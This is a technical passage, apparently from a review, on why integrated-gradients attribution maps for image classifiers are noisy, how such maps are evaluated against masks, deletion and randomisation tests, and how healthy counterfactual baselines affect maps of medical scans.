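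The early part of the path is noisy too. On Inception-v3, small random changes to each photograph produced a largest change in the map, relative to the map's own size, of 53% for the early map, 67% for the late map and 57% for the full one. If saturation were the only cause of instability, leaving out the late part should have reduced this change much more.

Saturation is also not sufficient to cause noise. In the one-variable function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, the gradient is zero on the saturated stretch, so the stretch adds nothing to the attribution. A saturated stretch adds noise only if the score is flat along the path but steep in directions off the path. Noise can also arise without saturation. The two-pixel function's score never levels off, yet its attributions are 6 and −5. The sideways slopes produce the noise, though much of it builds up where the score is saturated.

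*IG2* (2024) combines the two explanations. It defines saturation effects as the noise that accumulates where the output hardly changes, and it credits *Guided Integrated Gradients* with avoiding these areas. But that method selects pixels with small gradients without testing whether the score is flat.

The 2016 brightness experiment suggests why the gradients fail to cancel on the saturated stretch. Sundararajan and colleagues measured activations in the deepest block of Inception, which has 50,176 neurons, and found that their cosine distance from the full-brightness activations was below 0.01 once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.6. If the network's activations hardly change over the last 40% of the path, its gradients may not change much either. None of these studies tested that link directly.

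The figures from 2020 apply to logits. Attributing the probability $p$ instead reduces the contribution of the saturated part of the path, but only if the network is very confident there. The gradient of the class's own logit is multiplied by $p(1 - p)$, which is about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$ but 0.24 at $p = 0.6$, close to its maximum of 0.25. Miglani and colleagues therefore recommend plotting both the score and the size of the gradient along the path before trusting a map.

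### Path images unlike the training data

Training does little to constrain the gradients at the dim images early on the path. The clearest demonstration that this can matter comes from work on molecules. *WOMBAT* sets its networks' weights by hand so that they follow a known rule, which means an unexpected attribution can't be due to a learned shortcut.

One of these networks detects a particular group of atoms. In two molecules, integrated gradients gave a carbon atom outside the group more attribution than some atoms inside it. When the developers varied this carbon alone from absent to fully present, the output didn't change at any point. On the straight path, however, all the atoms become present gradually and together. When the network was close to its decision threshold, the partly present carbon increased the activation of a neighbouring atom, and the carbon's gradient was briefly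 positive. Integrated gradients added up these gradients, so the carbon received attribution, although no real molecule contains a partly present atom.

*WOMBAT* also presents two networks that give identical outputs on real molecules. In the example shown, one network's attributions rank the atoms perfectly, while the other's spread to surrounding atoms. This shows that a network's behaviour on inputs that never occur can determine its attribution map, though *WOMBAT* does not establish how often this happens in trained networks. The example doesn't violate implementation invariance, which applies only to networks that agree on every possible input, including those with partly present atoms.

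For image networks, the evidence is weaker and partly points the other way. *Sampling Matters in Explanations* (2025) reports that explanations got worse after a network was fine-tuned on images with added noise and randomly changed brightness. If unfamiliarity was the main problem, they should have improved, because the fine-tuning should have made dimmed images more familiar to the network. The paper's explanation is that the network learned to ignore the changes. Another possibility is that a network trained on dark images recognises objects earlier on the path, which lengthens the saturated stretch. The fine-tuning changed both noise and brightness, so the result can't separate their effects.

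The results of the saturation study are also hard to explain if unfamiliar images are the main cause. Images late on the path look most like the original photograph, yet the late maps were less stable and less faithful than the early ones.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) blame fine detail in particular in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*. The straight path introduces fine texture at the same rate as large shapes, and deep networks are known to be sensitive to small, fine-grained changes. Kim and colleagues argue that texture therefore triggers erratic gradients early on the path. In their example, a photograph of a flat-coated retriever, the class probability spikes along the path. But every image on a path from black contains the same proportion of fine detail as the photograph. The explanation therefore works only if the network handles that mixture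 worse when the image is dim, which would again be a problem with unfamiliar images. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion for choosing a path doesn't guarantee faithful attributions.

### Numerical error

Using too few steps can distort a map badly, and the completeness check can miss the error. For the two-pixel function, the right-hand sum gives attributions of 6.5 and −5.5 with ten steps, and 11 and −10 with one. Both pairs sum to exactly 1 because the slope along the path is constant, so the error comes entirely from the sideways part of the gradient.

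The exact integral is still $(6, -5)$, so adding steps can't remove this noise. Kapishnikov and colleagues and Miglani and colleagues both used 200 steps and still found noisy maps. Walker and colleagues used better-placed points, which didn't help ordinary integrated gradients much either. Numerical error therefore causes noise when the calculation is careless, but is probably a minor cause otherwise.

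### How brightness enters the map

Unlike the other causes, the factor $x_i - x_i'$ can make objects visible in the map even when the gradients are unrelated to the image. Suppose the average gradients were random numbers of about the same size everywhere. With a black baseline, each would be multiplied by the pixel's brightness. A pixel with brightness 0.9 would typically get nine times as much attribution as one with brightness 0.1, so the outline of bright objects would appear in the speckle. On a chest X-ray, the bones would stand out with a black baseline and the dark lungs with a white one, even if the network used neither.

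This follows from the formula. But the factor creates no attribution where the average gradient is zero, and for a linear score, multiplying by it turns each coefficient into a contribution. The factor makes noise from other sources take on the structure of the image. Walker and colleagues therefore treat it as a post-processing step, separate from the gradients.

A comparison in *Guided Integrated Gradients* suggests that a recognisable outline proves little. Kapishnikov and colleagues measured how well maps separated the annotated object from the background, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, scored about 0.61 on ImageNet, while integrated gradients scored between 0.63 and 0.67. On Open Images, another collection of photographs, the edge detector did better, with 0.606 against 0.557. On 165 photographs of the retina,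 integrated gradients beat the edge detector by a much wider margin, 0.833 to 0.643. The plain gradient scored 0.801 there, so most of the agreement with the annotations came from the gradients and brightness can't explain it.

### Which causes have direct evidence

Recent papers mostly propose a cause together with a method meant to remove it. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), for example, traces the problem to straight paths that are poorly aligned with the model's gradients. If such a method improves the attributions, that is indirect evidence for the proposed cause, because a new path changes the images, the gradients and the length of the saturated stretch at once.

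A comparison by Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, comes closer to separating the causes. They estimated how much attributions fluctuate between neighbouring pixels on six ImageNet networks, and integrated gradients was the noisiest of six methods on every network. An adaptive path that avoids large gradients reduced the estimated noise variance by a factor of 3 to 32, while *IDGI* reduced it by a factor of roughly 700 to 13,000. *IDGI* can use the same straight path as integrated gradients, including the same images and saturated stretch, but it divides up each change in score differently. This suggests that the sideways slopes are the main source of the fluctuation.

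The size of this effect is uncertain because the estimate depends on the scale of the attributions. Dividing them all by ten would reduce the variance a hundredfold without making the map more accurate, and *IDGI* produces smaller attributions because it drops large ones of opposite sign. Myana and colleagues warn that low noise doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. They trace the irregular gradients to training, which usually doesn't directly limit gradients with respect to the input, but they don't test this by training networks differently.

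The large contribution of the saturated stretch has been measured best, though only for logits and on three older networks. The sideways-slope mechanism is certain, and measurements on real networks fit it, but the claim that the slopes keep their directions along the path rests on very few images. *WOMBAT* proves that unfamiliar inputs can cause noise in specially built networks, but their importance for ordinary image classifiers remains a conjecture. Determining how much each cause contributes would require varying one at a time on the same networks and images, for example by training on dimmed photographs without added noise and measuring the sideways slopes before and after.

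## Telling noise from evidence the model uses

When an attribution map of a chest X-ray marks a spot outside the lesion, the mark may be attribution noise. The network may also be using a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the disease in the training data but has no medical connection to it. Or it may be using legitimate context, such as an enlarged heart in a patient with fluid around the lungs. The map can look the same in all three cases, even though noise is a fault in the map and only a shortcut is a fault in the network.

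Networks have relied on shortcuts in practice. Besides pen marks and traces of the scanner, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists the hospital where an X-ray was taken, chest drains, and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. Some cues are invisible to people. For example, networks can predict a patient's race from scans in which human experts see no sign of it.

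### Plausibility and faithfulness

An attribution map is plausible if it agrees with what human annotators marked, and faithful if it agrees with what the model uses. If a network relies on a hospital tag, a map that highlights the tag is faithful but implausible. A map that highlights the lesion instead is plausible but unfaithful, and it does more harm because it hides the network's reliance on the tag.

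Comparing an attribution map with a ground-truth mask measures the map's plausibility, but measuring its faithfulness requires changing the image or the network and observing the effect. The medical review *Applications of artificial intelligence in non–small cell lung cancer* defines faithfulness as sensitivity to counterfactual perturbations, and describes it as limited for integrated gradients and similar methods unless it has been validated for the task.

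### Comparing a map with a mask

If a map has four pixels with attributions 6, 2, 1 and 1, and only the first two lie inside the mask, then 2 of the total attribution of 10 lies outside it, so the out-of-mask share is 20%.

The other common measures mark all pixels with attributions above a threshold as lesion and lower the threshold step by step. AUC-ROC is the area under the curve that plots the share of lesion pixels marked against the share of healthy pixels marked. It equals the probability that a random lesion pixel has a higher attribution than a random healthy one, with ties counting half. PR-AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of marked pixels that lie in the lesion mask and recall is the share of the mask that is marked.

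| Inside the mask | Outside the mask | Out-of-mask share | AUC-ROC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2 | 1, 1 | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| 6, 1 | 2, 1 | 30% | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 2, 2 | 1.9, 1.9 | 49% | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both ranking measures use only the order of the pixels, so the third map gets a perfect score on each even though almost half of its attribution lies outside the mask. The map would look nearly uniform grey.

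AUC-ROC can also be misleadingly high for a map when the lesion is small. Suppose a scan has 10,000 pixels, 100 of them in the lesion, and 500 healthy pixels rank above the whole lesion. AUC-ROC is still 0.95, because 95% of the healthy pixels rank below the lesion. PR-AUC is only about 0.09, because a reader who starts with the brightest pixels goes through 500 healthy ones before reaching the lesion.

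PR-AUC and the out-of-mask share depend on the size of the lesion. A uniform map's out-of-mask share equals the healthy fraction of the image, so a share of 85% is worse than chance if the lesion fills half the scan and much better if it fills 5%. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* therefore compares the attribution inside each lesion with the lesion's share of the area. Across 47 patients, the attribution inside the lesion correlated moderately (0.405) with the quality of the network's segmentation. The paper adds that this correlation doesn't show that the maps identify clinically meaningful structures.

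The out-of-mask share also depends on how one treats signs and outliers. If the two healthy pixels had attributions of 5 and −5, they would cancel in a signed sum and the share would be 0%, while absolute values would give 10/18, or 56%. Geiger and colleagues cap attributions at the 99.9th percentile before computing their scores. In the four-pixel map, capping the 6 at 2 would raise the share from 20% to 33%.

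They also report the mean squared error between map and mask, which penalises a map for not filling the mask. Scaled to a maximum of 1, the first map in the table becomes 1, 0.33, 0.17 and 0.17, while the mask is 1, 1, 0 and 0. The error is 0.125, and eight ninths of it comes from the second lesion pixel, where the map is 0.33 instead of 1. But a network that detects a tumour by its rim doesn't need to use every pixel of the tumour.

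All these measures give a poor score to a map that accurately shows the network using a shortcut. They can also give a good score to a map that has little to do with the network, as the edge detector's scores in the previous section showed.

### Deleting and inserting pixels

Deletion and insertion tests, which researchers also used to compare baselines on photographs, measure how the network responds to changes in the image. If a map is faithful, deleting the highest-ranked pixels first should make the class score fall quickly. Inserting them first into an image without the evidence, such as a blurred copy, should make the score rise quickly, as Sarpong and Commey explain.

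Both tests assume that a change in the score comes from the evidence that was removed or restored. But an image with thousands of replaced pixels is unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. A neutral replacement value is particularly hard to find when the sign of a disease is something missing from the image. A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, can show up on an X-ray as a missing lung boundary, and replacing pixels with a flat value may erase more of that boundary, adding evidence for the disease.

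Both tests use only the pixels' ranking by attribution, so they can't detect attributions that are far too large or too small. They also can't show whether the important pixels are medically relevant, since deleting a hospital tag lowers the score if the network relies on it.

### A map with nothing outside the mask

Geiger and colleagues checked whether deletion tests work on medical images. They took integrated-gradients maps computed with an all-zero baseline and set every attribution outside the ground-truth mask to zero. If everything outside the mask counts as false, the resulting maps contain no false attributions. A deletion test that scores medically meaningful maps well should produce low curves for the mask-restricted maps.

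The researchers used scans of pneumothorax, MRI scans of brain tumours, and manometry recordings, which show pressure in the oesophagus over time. They deleted either the top-ranked pixels or increasingly large squares around the attribution map's centre of mass. They replaced the deleted pixels with either the image's mean, the midpoint between its darkest and brightest values, or the pixel-by-pixel average of healthy training images.

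According to the main text, the mask-restricted map did not get low curves on any of the three datasets. The supplement makes the weaker claim that the map's curves were not consistently among the lowest, particularly when the researchers deleted the top-ranked pixels. The results also changed with the replacement value, and the researchers found no criterion for choosing one.

They offer two explanations. The classifier may use information outside the annotated region, in which case an unrestricted map should rank some outside pixels highly. Alternatively, the score may fall mainly because the altered images look unfamiliar, in which case the curves reveal little about any map. The experiment could not separate these explanations because each deletion both removes information and distorts the image, and the curve shows only the resulting score. For example, a map with scattered attributions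 may get a low curve because it highlights evidence outside the lesion, or because replacing scattered pixels disrupts the network more than replacing one compact patch.

The mask-restricted map may also rank pixels poorly inside the lesion. Its ranking there still depends on the zero baseline, which gives dark pixels little or no attribution even when the model uses them. Once a deletion test has deleted all the pixels with non-zero attributions, the remaining pixels are tied, so the rest of the curve depends on an arbitrary order.

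Images with planted lesions could help show whether attribution outside the lesion mask is noise or evidence the model uses. For a different experiment, Geiger and colleagues inserted a tumour-shaped object into a random half of their healthy brain scans and trained a classifier to detect it. Apart from traces left by the editing, nothing outside the object should help the classifier. If a map restricted to the mask did badly even on these scans, evidence outside the mask would be an unlikely reason.

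Because of this result, they judge their maps by agreement with the masks rather than by deletion tests. Agreement is a reasonable test of whether a map looks right to a clinician, but it can't establish that the maps are more faithful, as their abstract describes them. If the classifier does use information outside the mask, a lower out-of-mask share could mean that a map leaves out real evidence.

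### Randomising the network's weights

Another kind of test changes the network instead of the image. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reason that a map can't explain what a network has learned if replacing the learned weights with random numbers leaves the map unchanged. They randomised the layers one after another from the output down to the input and compared the map with the original at each stage.

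"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tests whether attribution maps change when a network's weights are randomised, starting from the top layers. For integrated gradients, the result depended on how the maps were compared. In a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, the bird's shape remained visible in the map after several blocks of the Inception network had been randomised. The rank correlation between the original and new maps also stayed high for absolute attributions, but with the signs kept, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

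They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training images. Shuffling the labels changed the maps, particularly their signs, but the maps still showed the outline of each handwritten digit. They warn that an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

Two of the inventors of integrated gradients had already replied to a workshop version of this work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). Their reply, *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), traces the high correlations to two choices in the analysis.

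Including pixels that match the baseline raises the rank correlation between two attribution maps, because those pixels get zero attribution from any network. With a black baseline, this applies to nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical handwritten digit. Even two lists of random positive numbers correlate at more than 0.8 if half of their entries are zero in the same places. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the pixels that match the baseline, the correlation between absolute attributions dropped to about 0.4 once the output layer was random. Most of the remaining correlation came from the factor $x_i - x_i'$, since multiplying the same digits by random numbers gave 0.42.

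The other choice was to drop the signs of the attributions. With signs, the correlation fell to zero even when the black pixels were included. The sum of the attributions also approached zero, as completeness requires when the network no longer recognises the digit, but rescaling each map to its own range for display hides this.

The reply covers only handwritten digits, and Sundararajan and Taly state that they do not claim integrated gradients is trustworthy. The two sides largely agree on the numbers. The signed attributions depend strongly on the learned weights, while a picture of their absolute values shows the object's outline for almost any weights. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that the rank correlation for integrated gradients on an Inception network fell close to zero once the last layer was randomized.

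Passing the test is weak evidence, however, because noise passes it best. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show this for SSIM, a standard measure of visual similarity. For two patches $A$ and $B$ from the same place in two maps, SSIM is the product of two factors. One compares the patches' average values, and the other compares their patterns. With a small constant $c$, the factor for the patterns is

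$$\frac{c + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B)}{c + \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B)}.$$

If the two patches are independent noise, their covariance is close to zero, and so are this factor and the whole product. The maps then count as very different, which is the best possible result, although neither contains information about the network. The test therefore can't rank methods, because low similarity may come from sensitivity to the weights or from noise in the maps.

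A faithful map should also keep some of its structure after randomisation. If the lower layers don't respond to a smooth patch of lake, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it, so the lake should get little attribution both before and after. In ResNets, skip connections also carry much of the signal past the random weights. Binder and colleagues randomised a layer of a ResNet-34 and found that its 1,000 logits were still clearly correlated with the original ones.

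The choice of task also matters. A random network may highlight a lone digit on a black background because the picture contains nothing else. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) combined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes. On this task, guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, produced maps that focused on the relevant object and differed clearly from those of a random network. They did not test integrated gradients.

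The test can still expose a clear failure. In *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, randomising the last block of a network changed the predicted class in between a third and two thirds of the images, but the maps from one method, LeGrad, hardly changed, with correlations above 0.93. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves SSIM out of the comparison because of the problem with noise, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation measures, describes a version of the test that averages the results over slightly noisy copies of each image.

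### Planted shortcuts in X-rays

Researchers can avoid guessing what a network uses by planting a shortcut in its training data. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The hand X-rays were for a network that estimates a child's bone age in five categories, and the researchers pasted the hospital tag "MGH" onto every training image in the pre-puberty category. In other versions they used vertical stripes or a blurred background.

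They then confirmed that the network relied on the shortcut. They added the tag to untagged images that the network had assigned to another category, and counted how many switched to the tagged category. They classed a network as faulty if more than 85% switched and as normal if fewer than 10% did for any of the planted signals.

They defined the correct map for a faulty network and a tagged image as one that marks only the tag. They measured agreement with this map by SSIM, and regarded 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and more than 0.75 as high. Integrated gradients gave the following results for the tag.

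| Maps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network, tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Normal network, tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Faulty against normal network, both on tagged images | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Faulty against normal network, both on untagged images | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

Integrated gradients marked the tag when the network relied on it (first row), particularly for hands, but also when it didn't (second row). The difference between faulty and normal networks is 0.21 for hands, 0.06 for knees and 0.02 for dogs, and the difference for dogs is within the margin of error. A radiologist could therefore conclude very little from a highlighted tag on a knee X-ray.

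With a black baseline, the factor $x_i - x_i'$ is large for a bright tag on a dark background, which may explain part of the false alarm. It can't explain all of it, because the plain gradient has no such factor and produced similar scores for normal networks, 0.56 for hands and 0.42 for knees. SSIM may also inflate the scores, since two maps that are blank over most of the image agree there even if they differ elsewhere.

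The last row concerns someone who doesn't know about the tag and sees only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert such a person. The two networks' maps have low similarity, but noise and separate training could also cause that, and in practice people have only one network, so they can't make the comparison. All the attribution methods did poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

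In the same study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, were asked whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The explanations tested included SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the image, but not integrated gradients. The median rating of the faulty network was 3 out of 5 with SmoothGrad and 4 without any explanation. The SmoothGrad rating stayed at 3 when the researchers had warned participants about possible shortcuts.

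Integrated gradients did no better in an earlier study of this kind, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), which placed all birds in front of a sky and all dogs in front of a bamboo forest. The median rating with integrated gradients was 3 for both the normal network and the one that relied on backgrounds, while with plain gradients it fell from 4 for the normal network to 2 for the other.

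Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, planted shortcuts in chest X-rays used to diagnose cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted dark area to between 0% and 100% of the training images with the disease. The test images contained the same shortcuts, and the networks' measured accuracy rose with the share of altered images. Ordinary testing would therefore have made the faulty networks look better.

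Sun and colleagues scored each explanation by the share of the shortcut's pixels that ranked in the top 10% by attribution, using only images where the shortcut changed the diagnosis. Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the network relied on the shortcut. A version of SHAP, which estimates Shapley values for patches of the image, worked very well for the tag but poorly for the lines. They did not test integrated gradients, so their chest X-ray results can't be compared directly with its poor results on hands and knees.

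### Testing a suspected shortcut directly

The count that Adebayo and colleagues used to identify faulty networks requires no attribution map. Anyone who suspects that a network uses a tag can add the tag to images and see how many predictions change, or remove it and see whether the score falls. If many predictions change, the network uses the tag, whatever the map looks like. An attribution map is more useful for suggesting what to test. For a visible shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the map on images that contain the suspected feature, for the class associated with that feature.

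*RoentMod* (2025) notes that experts have to look through large sets of maps by hand to find shortcuts, and it presents a generative model that edits chest X-rays as another way to search for them. Realistic edits also reduce a problem with deletion tests, which show the model unfamiliar images. However, the result of an edit is ambiguous if it changes more than the suspected feature. Shortcuts without a location, such as a scanner's overall texture or a slight blur, are the hardest to find because no spot in the map corresponds to them and no small region can be erased to test them.

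## Baselines for medical images

A dark area in a medical image can be a sign of disease, whereas an all-black photograph usually shows nothing. In oesophageal manometry, for example, dark areas mean low pressure. A healthy swallow produces a wave of muscle contraction, called peristalsis, that carries the food down. In some patients the wave is weak or absent, and the recording stays dark where the wave should be. A pneumothorax can appear on a chest X-ray as a dark region or a missing lung boundary.

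Geiger and colleagues argue that a zero baseline suppresses attribution when a disease appears as dark pixels, because the factor $x_i - x_i'$ vanishes for those pixels. Suppose the score for absent peristalsis is $1 - x$, where $x$ is the pressure at the point the wave should pass, on a scale from 0 to 1. A patient with no contraction has $x = 0$ and a score of 1. The zero baseline has the same values, so the attribution is 0. If the baseline is instead a healthy recording with $x = 0.8$, which scores 0.2, the attribution is $(0 - 0.8) \times (-1) = 0.8$.

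The zero baseline in this example also fails the 2017 requirement that a baseline have a class score near zero, because a recording without any pressure is an extreme case of the disease. A white baseline avoids the problem here but causes it in other images, such as brain scans where a contrast agent makes tumours bright.

### Semantic missingness

Geiger and colleagues call the 2017 requirement basic missingness and replace it with a stricter one, semantic missingness. A baseline $\hat{x}$ for a scan $x$ and a disease class $y$ must meet three conditions:

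1. The class score $C_y(\hat{x})$ is close to zero.
2. $\hat{x}$ lies on the data manifold, the set of realistic images of this kind.
3. The distance $\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_2$ is small.

A healthy counterfactual image, which shows what the same patient's scan might look like without the disease, is meant to satisfy all three conditions. The realism condition rules out adversarial images. The closeness condition rules out scans of other healthy people, which could lead the map to attribute the prediction to differences in the ribs or the heart.

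Black, blurred and noisy baselines fail the condition of realism. Expected gradients uses training images, which are realistic individually, but most come from other patients, so the images along the path show two bodies overlaid. A path from a healthy counterfactual shows one patient in whom the disease gradually appears. The half-transparent tumour partway along this path is not realistic either, and Geiger and colleagues claim only that the images on the path are more likely to stay close to real ones.

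The definition doesn't specify how small the distance must be. It also describes the class score as a logit, but a logit of zero doesn't mean that the disease is absent. If both logits of a two-class network are zero, each class has a probability of 50%, so the first condition makes more sense for probabilities.

### What the two propositions prove

The theory starts from a perfect counterfactual $\mathrm{CF}^*$. It has a neutral class score and equals the scan everywhere except in a set $S$ of pathological pixels, and the difference in score depends only on those pixels. Geiger and colleagues prove that with this baseline

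$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x; \mathrm{CF}^*) = 0 \;\text{ for all } i \notin S, \qquad \sum_{i \in S} \mathrm{IG}_i(x; \mathrm{CF}^*) = C(x) - C(\mathrm{CF}^*).$$

The first proposition holds because the scan and the baseline have the same values outside $S$, so the factor $x_i - x_i'$ is zero there. By completeness, the attributions of the pixels in $S$ must then sum to the whole difference in score.

This is a modest result, because any baseline that equals the scan outside $S$ gives zero attribution there. Pasting a black patch over the tumour would have the same effect. The proposition also doesn't cover how attribution should be distributed within $S$.

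A clean attribution map can hide a shortcut. If a hospital tag appears in both the scan and the healthy version used as its baseline, the tag gets zero attribution even when the network relies on it. The baseline's class score may reveal this. If the network still predicts disease after the generator has removed the lesion, it must be using something the two images share. Such a baseline is an imperfect counterfactual because its score isn't neutral.

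Real counterfactuals are approximate, and the second proposition covers those. For any baseline $b$,

$$\lVert \mathrm{IG}(x; b) - \mathrm{IG}(x; \mathrm{CF}^*) \rVert_2 \;\le\; \Big( \tfrac{L}{2} \lVert x - \mathrm{CF}^* \rVert_2 + G_\infty \Big)\, \lVert b - \mathrm{CF}^* \rVert_2 .$$

Here $G_\infty$ is the largest gradient of any pixel along the paths, and $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change from one image to another. Moving the baseline changes the differences $x_i - b_i$ that multiply the gradients, which gives the term in the bracket with $G_\infty$. It also moves the path and so changes the gradients themselves, which gives the term with $L$. This second term has a factor of ½ because the path shifts by the full distance at the baseline and not at all at the scan, so by half the distance on average.

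The proposition bounds the worst-case error, so a baseline closer to the perfect counterfactual has a smaller maximum error but not necessarily a better map. For example, if a score equals $x_1$ regardless of $x_2$, the scan is $(1, 0.5)$ and the perfect counterfactual is $(0, 0.5)$, then the ideal attributions are $(1, 0)$. The baseline $(0.1, 0.5)$ is only 0.1 away from the perfect counterfactual but gives $(0.9, 0)$, while the black baseline $(0, 0)$ is 0.5 away and gives exactly $(1, 0)$. Geiger and colleagues correctly state the proposition as a comparison of upper bounds, but in their supplement they say it guarantees that attributions improve as the baseline approaches the perfect counterfactual.

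The bound also requires the gradient to change gradually, so it does not apply to ReLU networks, whose gradient jumps at every kink. Even for a smooth network, $L$ may be so large that the bound is of little practical use.

Experiments are therefore needed to show whether closeness helps in practice. In the brain scans with planted tumours, the perfect counterfactual is the scan before the tumour was added. Geiger and colleagues moved the baseline in steps from this scan, through their generated approximations, to an all-zero image. The out-of-mask share, PR-AUC and mean squared error all gradually worsened. In another test, they added increasing noise to the generated baselines for real scans, and the maps deteriorated on all three of their datasets. But noise makes a baseline both less realistic and more distant, so this test can't separate the two effects.

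### Two ways to generate a healthy scan

One of the generators Geiger and colleagues used is a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image into a short list of numbers, its latent code, and reconstructs the image from that code. They started from the code of the diseased scan and adjusted it by gradient descent until the classifier was 99% confident that the decoded image was normal, or 50 iterations had passed. They relied on the starting point to keep the result close to the scan and included no loss term for this.

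The other generator is a diffusion model, which has learned to turn noisy images into clean ones. They added noise to the scan, then had the model remove it while steering towards the class "healthy". This procedure doesn't use the classifier. They applied 70% of the noising steps to manometry and brain scans, which leaves only the coarse structure, but only 20% to chest X-rays. Finally, they pulled regions that had changed only slightly back towards the original scan. This step reduces attribution in those regions whether or not the classifier uses them, so it may account for part of the diffusion model's good results.

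### Results on three kinds of image

Geiger and colleagues trained one classifier per dataset and computed maps for 80 manometry recordings, 263 chest X-rays with pneumothorax and 277 MRI scans with brain tumours. The table below gives the out-of-mask share, where lower is better.

| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Ones | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
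| Blurred scan | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Uniform noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 50 training images | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| One random healthy image | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 50 healthy images | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Mean of healthy images | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Counterfactual, diffusion | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Counterfactual, VAE | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

Compared with a baseline of zeros, the best counterfactual baseline lowers the share of attribution outside the masks from 0.85 to 0.72 for manometry, from 0.92 to 0.85 for chest X-rays and from 0.65 to 0.60 for brain scans. Most of the attribution still falls outside the masks on every dataset, but for manometry the share inside nearly doubles, from 0.15 to 0.28. Averaging over 50 counterfactuals instead of using one changes the shares by at most 0.02.

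These figures look worse than they are because the masks are small. A blank map's mean squared error would equal the fraction of the image that the mask covers, and all the standard and counterfactual baselines have errors between 0.013 and 0.049. The masks therefore probably cover only a few per cent of each image, in which case a uniform grey map would have an out-of-mask share well above 0.9.

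On chest X-rays, simple baselines perform almost as well as counterfactual ones. The blurred scan scores 0.87, slightly better than the VAE counterfactual and slightly worse than the diffusion one. An all-ones baseline matches the best counterfactual on PR-AUC, at 0.15. Counterfactuals have a clearer advantage on manometry, where the VAE counterfactual reaches a PR-AUC of 0.32, compared with 0.22 for the best standard baseline and 0.19 for all zeros. On the brain scans, an all-zeros baseline was the best of the simple choices, probably because the tumours are mostly bright.

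An all-zeros baseline gives dark pixels little or no attribution, but this can't explain the whole pattern of results. If it were the only problem, an all-ones baseline should do better on manometry, where the disease is dark, but it did slightly worse. An all-ones baseline represents maximum pressure everywhere, which is no closer to a healthy swallow than zero pressure everywhere.

Baselines from healthy people also performed worse than the counterfactuals on all three datasets. This supports the closeness condition, since those images are healthy but don't match the patient's anatomy.

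### Objections and replies

**Errors of the generator.** A generated image may alter healthy tissue or leave part of the disease in place. Geiger and colleagues measured how far the counterfactuals were from real healthy images using the Fréchet distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of image features, here taken from the classifier. On brain scans, the distance was 1,240 for diseased scans, 814 for diffusion counterfactuals and 291 for VAE counterfactuals. On chest X-rays, it was 414 for diseased scans and 348 and 388 for the counterfactuals, while two sets of real healthy X-rays were only 21 apart. The generators brought the X-rays only slightly closer to healthy ones by this measure, which may be why blurring does about as well on X-rays.

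They reply that the baseline need not be perfect, because integrated gradients weights each change by the classifier's gradients. A generator's mistake gets no attribution if it doesn't affect the classifier's output. Their comparison with plain difference maps, which show the scan minus its counterfactual, supports this. In the difference maps, 87% to 97% of the total difference lay outside the masks, and the share was lower for integrated gradients in every case. For manometry, however, the VAE difference map had about the same PR-AUC as integrated gradients (0.33 against 0.32).

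The VAE search is circular because it uses the classifier to construct the baseline for explaining that same classifier. It might find an unrealistic change that lowers the class score, and the map would then highlight this change. The reply is that the diffusion model gives similar results without using the classifier. The scores support this reply, since the diffusion counterfactual beats every simple baseline in the table on all three datasets. But without the classifier, nothing guides the generator to remove a shortcut that only the classifier uses, and a shortcut that stays in the baseline gets no attribution. Guiding the generator with the classifier makes the shortcut more likely to change and show up in the map.

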